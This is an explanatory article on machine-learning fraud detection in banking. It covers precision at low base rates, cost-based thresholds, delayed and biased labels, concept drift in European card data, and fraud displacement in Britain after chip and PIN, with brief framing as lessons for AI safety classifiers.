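# Machine learning fraud detection in banking and its lessons for AI safety classifiers

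## How banks screen payments for fraud

Machine learning fraud detection uses statistical models, trained on records of past payments, to estimate how likely a new payment is to be fraudulent. Banks and card companies have used such models since the early 1990s and now use them to score card purchases, transfers and wires, often in a fraction of a second. Because fraud is rare, even a good model raises many false alarms. Fraudsters also change their methods once a bank has learned to stop them.

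AI developers now face a very similar task. A safety classifier is an automated check that flags dangerous requests to an AI model, or dangerous outputs from it, among a far larger number of harmless ones. People who want dangerous help look for ways around the check, and banks have dealt with such opponents for much longer than AI developers have.

### From authorisation request to label

When someone buys a $200 pair of headphones online by card, the shop sends an authorisation request through its own bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook on card fraud, describes five layers of control that the request can go through. The first is a set of conventional security checks on whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase, and whether there have been too many attempts. The second is a set of blocking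 rules, which investigators write by hand and which use only the information in the request. One example in the handbook is a rule that refuses internet payments to unsecured websites. Blocking rules have to run within milliseconds and make very few mistakes, because they turn customers away before anyone has looked at the case.

If the payment passes, the system adds context, such as how much the cardholder usually spends, how many payments the card has made that day, and where the last purchases took place. Some hand-written rules use this richer record. One might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A trained model uses the same record and weighs many items at once, including combinations no investigator has thought of. It outputs a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank sets a threshold,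 and a payment that scores above it becomes an alert, meaning the system either blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

In the handbook's scheme, the model scores a payment only after the bank has authorised it. An alert then comes too late to stop the headphones purchase, but it can stop the next one because the bank blocks a suspect card at once. Other systems score payments before authorisation. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the payment company Ant International, where every card payment triggers a scoring request and the decision must be ready within 250 milliseconds. A model that scores before authorisation does some of what the statisticians Bolton and Hand call fraud prevention, which includes PINs and passwords, and some of what they call fraud detection, which begins once someone has committed the fraud.

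An investigator who receives the alert calls the cardholder, asks about the headphones and records the payment as genuine or fraudulent. That verdict is a label, which will be used to train the next version of the model. Investigators also check the card's other recent payments, so one alert can yield several labels. But they can check only a few alerts a day, and according to the handbook, they may start to ignore alerts when too many prove false. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) points out that payments over Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's wire system, are final once they settle, so a check on a wire is useful only if the investigator finishes it before the bank releases the money.

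Fraud that raises no alert usually comes to light when the cardholder sees the charge on a statement and disputes it. The bank may then reverse the charge, which is called a chargeback. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *TRIDENT-Seq* that this can happen months after the purchase. Because of this delay, every model learns from somewhat old fraud. If the cardholder overlooks a fraudulent charge, it is recorded as a legitimate payment. A blocked payment can never produce a chargeback, so unless the customer complains, a wrong block looks just like a right one in the data.

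Payment fraud has a victim with a reason to complain, but money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as honest money) usually does not, because the customer who sends the payment is often a party to the crime. A bank that suspects laundering files a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities about possible crime, and may never learn whether it was right. The rest of this section covers payment fraud, where banks eventually get reliable labels.

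### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 10,000, or 0.1%, are fraudulent. That share is the base rate. The numbers are illustrative, but Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp give the same proportion for card transactions in *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They point out that a system that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no fraud, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to a model's worth.

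Suppose a model catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. Its detection rate, also called recall, is 80%, and its false-positive rate is 0.5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| All payments | 57,950 | 9,942,050 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 57,950 alerts, 8,000 are right. The share of alerts that are truly fraudulent is the model's precision, here 13.8%, or about one in seven. A false-positive rate of half a percent sounds small, but it applies to a group 999 times the size of the fraudulent one. For a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and a base rate b,

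precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

The same model's precision depends heavily on how common fraud is. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be 62%. At one in 100,000, it would catch 80 frauds but raise about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 600 would be correct. For half its alerts to be correct at the original base rate, without catching any less fraud, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.08%.

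### The cost of a wrong block

One alert in seven may still be good business, since a missed fraud usually costs much more than a wrong block. Let L be the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through and c the cost of blocking a legitimate one. For a payment with probability p of being fraudulent, approval has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, because only a wrong block costs anything. The bank should therefore block when

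p × L > (1 − p) × c, that is, when p > c / (c + L).

With c = $10 and L = $200, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%, so the bank should block the headphone purchase even if it is 95% likely to be honest. At the threshold, the bank blocks about twenty honest payments for each fraud it stops. Those blocks cost $200 in total, which equals the loss it prevents. The threshold falls as the amount at stake rises. If c stays at $10, the bank should block a payment that puts $2,000 at risk once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.5%, but allow one that risks $20 unless the chance exceeds a third.

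The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of payments with a score of 5% are fraudulent. Many models do not produce calibrated scores. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, for example, Han and colleagues give fraudulent and legitimate examples equal total weight in training, so that the far more numerous legitimate payments do not dominate. The network's raw scores are therefore what they would be if half of all payments were fraudulent. At a true base rate of 0.1%, a payment with a 4.8% chance of fraud would score about 98%, and a bank that applied the 4.8% threshold to the raw score would block many legitimate customers.

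Their system avoids the problem by ranking payments by score and intervening on the top 0.5%, instead of using the cost rule. This only requires the scores to put payments in the right order. A fixed budget suits a company that wants to limit the trouble it causes customers, or a bank with a fixed number of investigators. But the budget does not grow in a week of heavy fraud, so more fraud gets through.

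The bank must also know L and c. It can find the loss on a fraudulent payment fairly easily in its accounts, but the cost of a wrong block includes losing customers who switch to another card without saying so, and the bank mostly has to guess that part. The rule also assumes that losses can be added together and traded off against each other, so a thousand losses of $200 count the same as one of $200,000, whoever bears them. This is a reasonable approximation for a card issuer that refunds its customers, but a poor one where a single error does harm that no refund can repair.

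### From hand-written rules to transaction models

The first computer systems for spotting card fraud applied fixed rules. Mellon Bank's system flagged any account with more than four transactions in one day, with no allowance for holidays or for customers who shop a lot, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. Each day it flagged up to 1,000 transactions and investigators made about 150 calls, but they found only one fraud a week. In the early 1990s Mellon installed a neural network from a company called Nestor. A neural network is a model that adjusts many internal weights until its outputs fit past examples. Flags fell to about 400 accounts a day, and investigators found four frauds a day. The share of flags that turned out to be fraud therefore rose from roughly one in 7,000 to one in 100. Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly described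 the approach in a 1994 paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*.

Nestor's larger rival was HNC, a San Diego company whose Falcon system grew out of military research on spotting tanks among boulders and trees. Falcon scored each account with two models, one built from the fraud records of all HNC's clients and another from the cardholder's own habits. The shared records mattered because a single bank sees only a little of each kind of fraud. Machine Learning Times traces Falcon to 1992, when a small group of competing banks agreed to pool their data because almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent, ten times the rate in the example above. American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon by the late 1990s. FICO, the credit-scoring company, later bought HNC, and its *Fraud Prevention* reports that Falcon now covers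 more than 4 billion cards.

Many later systems rely on gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a payment, and boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) says these models are popular because they are fast to train and run, easy to tune, and at or near the best accuracy on many tasks that use data in tables. A tree model scores each payment as a separate row, which is a weakness in fraud detection because engineers have to decide in advance which facts about the past to compute and include in that row.

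The newest models take the payment history itself as input. They use the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, but train it on sequences of payments. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes a case that shows why this is useful. After a payment was rejected, someone tried a new card on the same device. That was rejected too. The next attempt used a different card and device but the same internet address, and it succeeded 120 seconds after the first attempt. The sequence looks like a person working through stolen cards, though each attempt might look ordinary by itself.

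Such models do most of their learning without fraud labels. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model that learns to predict a cardholder's next transaction. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to fill in hidden parts of customer records from Revolut, a financial technology company. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, the Visa model learned from six billion card transactions and the Revolut model from 24 billion events in the accounts of 26 million people.

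Ant International first trains its network to match the earlier part of a customer's history to a summary of what came next, among decoys from other customers. With random decoys, the network could find the match from how busy the account was, and the top 0.5% of its scores later included only 5.64% of risky payments. With decoys of similar activity, that figure was 24.62%. A second training stage uses labelled payments to adapt the network to fraud. In Ant's wallet business, a pretrained network given only 76 labelled frauds caught 27.75% of risky payments, while the same design trained from scratch on all 732 caught 10.41%. Needing fewer labelled frauds may be the main benefit of pretraining for a business with few confirmed cases.

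### Evidence from live use

Most published results for these models either compare them with an older model on recorded data or come from the company that sells the product. Yeh and colleagues report that Visa's model improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the production systems. Stripe, a payment processor, announced in 2025 that its transaction model had raised detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals make small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports gains of up to 85.5% for card fraud and 27.4% for transfers on the US ACH network, compared with JPMorgan's task-specific models.

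Percentage gains like these are hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 10% to 18.5% and a rise from 50% to 92.5% are both gains of 85%, but they mean very different things to a bank. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives Stripe's improvement as a rise from 59% to 97%. A bank can also raise its detection rate by flagging more payments. JPMorgan's result for wires is more informative in this respect because the model found more fraudulent transfers at the same alert limit and without flagging a larger sum of money.

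The best evidence comes from a randomised test at Ant International, a payment company rather than a bank. From 8 June to 14 October 2026, it randomly assigned about 28 million transactions to its new transaction model, to regularly refitted boosted trees, or to an older neural network. All three ran under the same business rules and 0.5% budget. Losses, as a share of successful payments, were 37.9% lower with the new model than with the trees and 24.1% lower than with the older network.

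For small merchants the company split the test in two. During the first eight weeks the models only scored payments and blocked none, so that blocking would not hide any fraud. The top 0.5% of scores contained 29.8% of the risky transactions for the new model and 7.4% for the trees. When the models then made real decisions, the new model's chargeback rate was 28.3% lower than the trees', with a 95% confidence interval from 10.7% to 42.4%. The two results are roughly consistent. A model that stops 7.4% of fraud lets 92.6% through, and one that stops 29.8% lets 70.2% through, which is about 24% less. Catching four times as much fraud therefore cut losses by only about a quarter, because both models still missed most of it. The illustrative model above, which caught 80% while flagging a similar share of payments, is optimistic by comparison, although small merchants are a hard case because 77%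 of their payments come with no customer history.

Ant's results call for caution because the company tested its own product. It also counted outcomes only until 25 October, when the latest payments had had just 11 days to attract a chargeback. All three groups had the same cut-off, so it probably distorts the totals more than the comparison. The company's two papers also attribute the same results to systems they describe differently. *TRIDENT-Seq* presents a history encoder with 93 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* presents a model with about 7 billion that also uses links between users. The test is good evidence that the new system beat the old ones, but it does not show which part of the system produced the improvement. Other companies may not see gains this large. *Rethinking User Encoders* (2026) describes a 14-day live test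 on another large payment system in which a new way of representing users cut the loss rate by 0.71%.

There is less evidence on general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on the use of these models in fraud detection and investigation. None of the sources reported clean figures for the time or money each decision took, and none tested whether the model's probabilities were calibrated. The survey has little on card payments at banks, so it may miss work that banks don't publish.

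*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) has since supplied some of the missing numbers. Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of recorded payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase through a system built on a commercial language model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had a detection rate 21.6 percentage points below that of boosted trees when it was shown one payment at a time, but 5 points above when it was also shown the customer's recent history. The full system also corrects borderline decisions with rules that a separate program has checked against past outcomes, and it beat even periodically retrained trees by 8.1 points. However, it took an average of 1.45 seconds per payment, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the trees, and Tan and colleagues intend it for difficult cases that a faster model has already picked out. Fraud made up 5% of their sample, fifty times the base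 rate in the example above, so the system's precision would be lower on ordinary traffic.

The language model's advantage was clearest in the eighth week, when a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds of a new kind. The full system's detection rate on these frauds was 41.7 percentage points higher than that of trees trained once and never updated. Periodic retraining improved the trees' rate by only 9.2 points, because their latest version predated the attack.

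## Changing fraud and late labels in 75 million card payments

A bank can retrain its fraud model every night and still have an outdated model, because reliable labels for the newest payments arrive days or months later. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues measured the effect of that delay in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), a study of more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. It extends a shorter paper by the same five researchers, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015). They worked at universities in Brussels and Milan and at Worldline, the payment processor that supplied the data.

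The payments come in two blocks. The first runs from September 2013 to January 2014 and holds 21.8 million payments, of which 0.19% were fraudulent. The second runs from August 2014 to May 2015 and holds 54.8 million, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. The two blocks cover 432 days, with a gap of more than six months between them, although the paper calls this three years of data.

The researchers replayed these records one day at a time. Each day a model scored every payment, and investigators could check up to 100 cards, with their verdicts available by the end of the day. Labels for all other payments arrived after a fixed delay, seven days in most tests and fifteen in others, and a payment that nobody had disputed by then counted as genuine. The model then retrained on the labels available so far. The fixed delay is a simplification, because real disputes come in one by one, some much later.

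Every model in the study was a random forest, which averaged the outputs of 100 decision trees. Because fraud was rare, each tree learned from all the available frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments.

### Changes in customers and changes in fraudsters

Let x stand for everything the model knows about a payment and y for whether it is fraudulent. Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of the two:

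P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(x, y).

Dal Pozzolo (2015), in *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, his doctoral thesis, breaks this change into parts. Since P(x, y) = P(x | y) × P(y), the joint distribution changes if the base rate P(y) changes, or if the payments within a class start to look different. Customers who shop more before Christmas change P(x | genuine). Fraudsters who adopt a new method change P(x | fraud). The model is trying to estimate the chance of fraud given x, which depends on both of these and on the base rate b:

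P(fraud | x) = P(x | fraud) × b / (P(x | fraud) × b + P(x | genuine) × (1 − b)).

A bank cannot tell from the falling precision of its alerts alone whether genuine customers or fraudsters have changed their behavior. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, and late-night gift card orders make up 5% of fraudulent payments and 0.01% of genuine ones. About half of these orders are then fraudulent. That share falls to 25% if genuine customers place them three times as often in December, but also if fraudsters place them a third as often.

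To test for drift, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model at the start of each block and never updated it, and retrained another every day on the late labels. With a fifteen-day delay, 24 of every 100 cards checked using the updated model were fraudulent in both blocks, compared with 20 in the first block and 23 in the second using the frozen model. One sentence in the paper says the frozen model did better, but the paper's results table and the thesis both show that the updated model did.

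Retraining may have helped so little because the newest late labels were already fifteen days old. The researchers also trained an ideal model on correct labels for every payment of the last fifteen days, which no bank could have. It found 27 fraudulent cards per 100 in the first block and 31 in the second. It used as many days of payments as the updated model, so the three to seven additional cards it found per 100 are a fair measure of the delay's effect.

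These comparisons show that the payments changed, but they do not separate changes in customers' habits from changes in fraudsters' methods. The 2015 paper attributes a drop in precision in December 2013 to cardholders' behaviour before Christmas, a plausible explanation that the researchers did not test. Dal Pozzolo concedes in his thesis that the source of a change is generally hard to identify.

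A bank with enough labels could partly separate changes in fraudulent payments from changes in genuine ones. If the model and its threshold stay fixed, the detection rate can change only when fraudulent payments change, and the false-positive rate only when genuine ones do. The study's threshold moved every day to keep the number of alerts constant, so its results can't be used this way. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) recommend monitoring essentially these two rates, because a change in the base rate alone changes precision, as in the previous section's example, but not these rates.

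### Quick verdicts and late labels

In the first block, customers made about 160,000 payments a day. By the evening, the bank had labels only for the payments that investigators had checked.

The quick verdicts are a biased sample because investigators check only the payments that the model ranks as most suspicious each day. More than half of these may be fraud, compared with 0.2% of all payments. The genuine payments among them are ones that looked like fraud, so ordinary grocery orders hardly ever appear. A model trained on these verdicts learns to tell fraud from suspicious-looking genuine payments, but it learns very little about ordinary ones. Its alerts then determine which payments investigators check the next day, so a kind of fraud that it ranks low may stay out of the sample until customers report it.

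Late labels cover all payments but are out of date. The simplest way to combine them with investigators' quick verdicts is to pool both in one training set, but this works badly because the late labels far outnumber the verdicts. As a rough estimate for the first block, eight days of late labels cover about 1.28 million payments, including about 2,400 frauds, while seven days of quick verdicts add only about 700 payments. If 54% of those 700 are fraudulent, matching the pooled model's precision, the other 320 or so are false alarms that investigators have corrected. Each tree draws about 2,800 genuine payments at random from nearly 1.3 million, so on average it includes fewer than one of these corrected false alarms. Each tree also learns from all the frauds, but only about one in seven of them comes from the quick verdicts.

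Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried importance weighting, a standard correction for biased samples. It gives each example the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y),

where s = 1 means that investigators checked the payment. Payments of a kind that they rarely check therefore count for more in training. When the researchers applied this to a model trained only on quick verdicts, its precision fell from 73% to 59% in the first block and from 73% to 68% in the second. They explain that investigators are most likely to check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gives the least weight to the examples that matter most for the next day's alerts. The weighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may account for part of the fall. When the researchers instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500, the correction worked.

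### Two models with one combined score

Their solution was to train one model on the quick verdicts and another on the late labels, and to combine the two fraud scores:

combined score = α × quick-label score + (1 − α) × late-label score.

They set α to 0.5, a simple average. Suppose investigators have time to check two of these four payments:

| Payment | Quick-label score | Late-label score | Combined score |
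|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by a new method | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Fraud by a familiar method | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| Genuine but unusual holiday booking | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary grocery order | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.435 |

Used alone, the quick-label model would send investigators the new fraud and the legitimate grocery payment, because its training data contain almost no ordinary shopping. The late-label model would send them the familiar fraud and the legitimate holiday booking, because its data are too old to include their recent verdicts on similar bookings. Combining the scores puts both frauds at the top. Investigators can check only 100 of the 160,000 payments, so a payment usually needs a very high score from both models to raise an alert.

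The combined model had the highest precision in both blocks. These results are for a seven-day delay:

| Model | Learns from | Alert precision, 2013–14 | Alert precision, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Both kinds of label, separately | 75% | 77% |
| Quick-label | Investigators' verdicts | 73% | 73% |
| Ideal | Correct labels for all payments of the last week | 58% | 63% |
| Pooled | Both kinds of label, mixed | 54% | 61% |
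| Late-label | All payments more than a week old | 50% | 57% |

In the second block, 37 of every 100 cards checked using the combined model were fraudulent, compared with 25 for the pooled model. These figures are lower than those for payments because one stolen card often produces several fraudulent payments. Daily precision varied with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, but the combined model also ranked first when the researchers compared the models day by day.

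The combined model even beat the ideal model, which had correct labels for every recent payment. The researchers think this is because the ideal model learns mostly from ordinary payments, while the combined model's quick-label half learns from payments as risky as the ones it has to rank. The two models also differ in how much past data they use, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

In the thesis, choosing the best weight for each day with hindsight raised precision by at most one percentage point over equal weighting. Adding investigators helped more. When they checked 300 payments a day instead of 100, the extra labels raised the combined model's precision on its 100 riskiest payments from 72% to 78% in the 2013 data. Checking 500 raised it to 79%.

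The researchers also created sudden drift by joining months from different years. When the payments jumped from October 2013 to September 2014, the pooled model's average precision fell from 76% in the month before to 39% in the month after, while the combined model's fell from 79% to 59%. In another test, precision rose for both models after the jump. Across ten such tests in the 2017 paper, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for the late-label model.

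### Why the study measures precision among the alerts

Many papers on fraud detection compare models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraudulent payment a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Investigators check only the highest-ranked payments, but AUC depends on the whole ranking. Suppose 300 of a day's 160,000 payments are fraudulent. One model ranks 1,000 genuine payments first, followed by all 300 frauds. Its AUC is 99.4%, but investigators who check the top 100 payments find no fraud. A second model ranks 100 frauds first and scatters the other 200 randomly among the remaining payments. Investigators would find fraud in all of the top 100 payments, even though this model's AUC is only about 67%.

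The real models differed in the same way, though much less. In the second block, the quick-label model had the lowest AUC (0.87) but a precision of 73%, compared with 63% for the ideal model, which had the highest AUC (0.96). Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore judge a system by the share of frauds among the alerts that investigators can handle.

Precision within a fixed alert budget has a drawback too, because it depends on how much fraud there is to find. All the models improved in February 2015, when the number of fraudulent cards was highest. The amount of fraud also varied in the newer Coinbase payments that Tan and colleagues used, from 38 to 235 confirmed cases a week. On a day with only 50 fraudulent cards, a system that finds 40 of them in 100 checks has a precision of 40%, even though it found 80% of the fraudulent cards. For tests on past data, the researchers therefore divide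 precision by the highest value possible that day.

Precision also doesn't measure how much fraud gets through. The second block had about 440 fraudulent payments a day, so 100 alerts at 77% precision catch only about a sixth of them. The benefit is somewhat larger than that fraction, because the bank blocks each stolen card it finds. For the same reason, the researchers count small and large frauds equally. Fraudsters often test a stolen card with a small purchase, so catching that purchase can prevent a large loss.

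### Blocked payments have no outcome

The models in the study scored payments that the bank had already authorised, so the researchers could assume that every payment would eventually have a label. A model that blocks payments does not produce such complete records. A Stripe talk published by InfoQ gives the example of a company that starts to block payments with a score above 50. After a merchant complains that the system is turning away good customers, the company considers raising the threshold to 70. It cannot tell from its recent records how much fraud this would let in, because it has blocked every payment with a score between 50 and 70. The data it used to validate the model were already two months old at launch.

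Retraining can make this worse. If the old model blocks a certain kind of fraud, the new training data contain few confirmed examples of it, and the new model may let it through again. Dal Pozzolo also cites the statistician David Hand's warning that comparisons on such data favour the existing model. If the old model missed a fraud and no customer reported it, the payment is recorded as genuine, and a new model that flags it appears to have raised a false alarm.

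One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the payments that the model would block. The example model from the previous section flags 57,950 of 10 million payments. If the bank approves 1% of these, about 580 payments go through, of which about 80 turn out to be fraudulent. Each approved payment represents 100 flagged ones, so the bank can estimate that the model flags about 8,000 frauds. Customers report the 2,000 frauds that the model missed, which gives an estimated detection rate of 80%.

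At $200 per fraud, the sample costs $16,000. The bank recovers about $5,000 of this by avoiding 500 wrong blocks at $10 each. The estimate of precision, 13.8%, has a margin of error of about three percentage points. To halve that margin, the bank would have to let through four times as many payments.

The sample can include some kinds of payment more often than others. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes methods that more often select payments with a low expected cost or an uncertain score. A bank might let through 5% of the payments under $50 that it would otherwise block, but only 0.1% of those over $1,000. It can still estimate overall rates if it records each payment's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. For eight weeks of its small-merchant test, Ant International blocked nothing, so it let through all the fraud that its models would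 have stopped.

Investigators' checks leave a similar gap because they rarely cover payments with low scores. No weighting can correct for a kind of payment that nobody checks. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, proposes choosing cases partly at random, so that the riskiest claims are the most likely to be chosen but every claim has some chance.

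In 2015 and 2017, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rejected the idea of checking low-risk payments to gather information. They argued that investigators would ignore such requests, and that each one would take time away from a riskier case. The thesis, however, suggests using about 5% of alerts this way, which would be five of the 100 daily checks. If the bank chose those five at random from all payments, it would find a fraud about once in 100 days, so it matters a lot which payments it checks. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) tested several strategies on real card data and found that far fewer worked in practice than expected.

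### Research from 2025 and 2026

The payments in the study are now more than eleven years old, and its label delays look short compared with current estimates. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for fraud labels at 30 to 180 days. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), companies commonly observe payments for 120 days or more when evaluating a fraud model.

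Some recent work tries to detect drift before the labels arrive. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical process control, a technique from industrial quality checks, in a system for American Express. Without labels, a bank using any of these methods can observe the mix of payments, P(x), but not the chance that a given kind of payment is fraudulent. If fraudsters switch to purchases that many honest customers also make, the mix hardly changes, so the bank has little to detect.

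Another approach is to estimate a model's performance from its own scores. If 1,000 alerts have an average score of 30%, the bank expects about 300 frauds. This works only if the scores are calibrated, and drift tends to destroy calibration. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that the estimates then usually overstate the model's performance. Prati and de Faria use scores in a similar way, but only until the real label arrives. In their tests on real data, this gave a good estimate of the detection rate in some settings but only partly corrected the estimate of precision.

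A change in the mix of payments can also be harmless. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public set of 590,000 online payments and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) describes a test on what appears to be the same data, with models trained on the earliest 75% of payments and tested on the rest. The AUC of boosted trees was only 0.002 lower than in a test that ignored time order, while the AUC of a neural network that reads sequences was 0.063 lower. AUC can stay high even when performance declines among the highest-scored payments, so the trees may have lost more than this suggests.

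*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a clearer decline. Over four successive periods, the F1 score of a model that looks for unusual payments, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the original but also got worse over time. The fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13% during the sharpest drop. A lower fraud rate by itself reduces F1, but probably by much less than the whole decline.

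Dasari also compared ways of deciding when to retrain in 3,933 simulated runs. When the data changed suddenly or gradually, retraining on a fixed schedule worked better than waiting for errors to rise or for a drift detector to respond. In the artificial data, models retrained on a schedule were about 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate after the change. Waiting for a signal worked better only when old patterns kept coming back. If the model also updated itself after every labelled example, the choice of when to retrain made no practical difference.

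These runs used artificial data and data on network traffic and loans, because the fraud data did not meet Dasari's requirement that drift measurably harm the model. The simulations also supplied every label immediately. A bank that waits months for its labels could not update its model after each payment and would notice a rise in errors much later.

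## How fraud in Britain moved after each new defence

The European card payments in the previous section changed over time, but the data could not show how much of the change came from fraudsters' own decisions. Britain's loss figures are more useful here because its payments industry has counted losses by type of fraud for over two decades, and several major defences took effect on known dates. After each one, some of the losses it targeted fell while losses of another kind grew. This may be displacement, which is when offenders move to another method, channel or target after a defence improves. (An AI developer may also cause displacement if a user it refuses turns to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.) But losses of another kind can also grow for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as the rise of online shopping.

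The figures below for 2004 to 2008 come from APACS, then the industry's payments association, as reported by Electronic Payments International. Those for 2021 to 2025 come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, and the latest ones come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance calls a fraud unauthorised if someone other than the account holder makes the payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

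| Losses, £ million | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card details used online, by phone or by post | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 412.5 | 360.5 | 423.5 | – |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | – |
| Cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the post | 187.3 | 83.9 | 64.3 | 81.1 | 107.0 | 112.6 | – |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 26.3 | 79.1 | 54.0 | – |
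| All card fraud | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 524.5 | 551.3 | 594.9 | – |
| All unauthorised fraud | – | – | – | 730.4 | 708.7 | 703.4 | 343.5 |
| Authorised push payment fraud | – | – | – | 583.2 | 459.7 | 576.4 | 316.0 |

### Chip and PIN

Until the mid-2000s, British shops read the magnetic stripe on a customer's card and checked a signature. A criminal could copy the stripe onto a blank card or forge the signature on a stolen one. Chip and PIN added a chip that is much harder to copy and replaced the signature with a four-digit PIN. The scheme began on 1 January 2005. From 14 February 2006, customers had to use the PIN in shops equipped for it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

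The PIN made stolen cards much less useful. Losses on cards that were lost, stolen or intercepted in the post fell by 55% between 2004 and 2006 and continued to fall until 2008. Electronic Payments International reported that losses at British retailers were 67% lower in 2009 than in 2004.

Counterfeit fraud fell by a quarter in 2005, but by 2008 it was well above its 2004 level. British cards still carried a magnetic stripe so they would work abroad. Criminals copied the stripes in Britain and used the copies in countries where shops and cash machines did not yet read chips. Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* put losses abroad on British cards at £207.6 million in 2007, which was 77% more than in 2006 and made up 39% of all card fraud.

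Counterfeit losses began a lasting decline only in 2009. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that the industry attributed the decline to the spread of chip terminals in other countries. Losses had dropped to £47.6 million by 2010 and were £4.7 million in 2025. This is the clearest case of displacement in the British record. The fraud moved to places without chip terminals and nearly disappeared as those places adopted them. Growth in online shopping cannot explain that pattern. APACS also gave some credit to banks' improving detection systems.

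### Online fraud and online shopping

The common account is that chip and PIN also drove criminals onto the internet. In the first half of 2005, losses on card payments made online, by phone or by post rose by 29%, while card fraud as a whole fell by 13%. Pinsent Masons reported APACS's view that the success of chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online.

However, remote card fraud was already growing quickly. It rose by 24% in 2004, in proportion to the number of remote transactions, according to Professional Security's *Credit Card Fraud Up*. Growth then slowed to 21% in 2005 and 16% in 2006, when it should have sped up if chip and PIN had pushed criminals online at once. It jumped to 37% in 2007, the first full year after PINs became compulsory, so there may have been a delayed effect.

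The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that losses from remote card fraud rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008, while online shopping rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion, so losses per pound of online spending fell by about 45%. That probably overstates the improvement, because the losses include phone and mail orders and the spending does not. If phone and mail orders grew more slowly than online shopping, the rate of fraud on all remote payments fell by less, or not at all.

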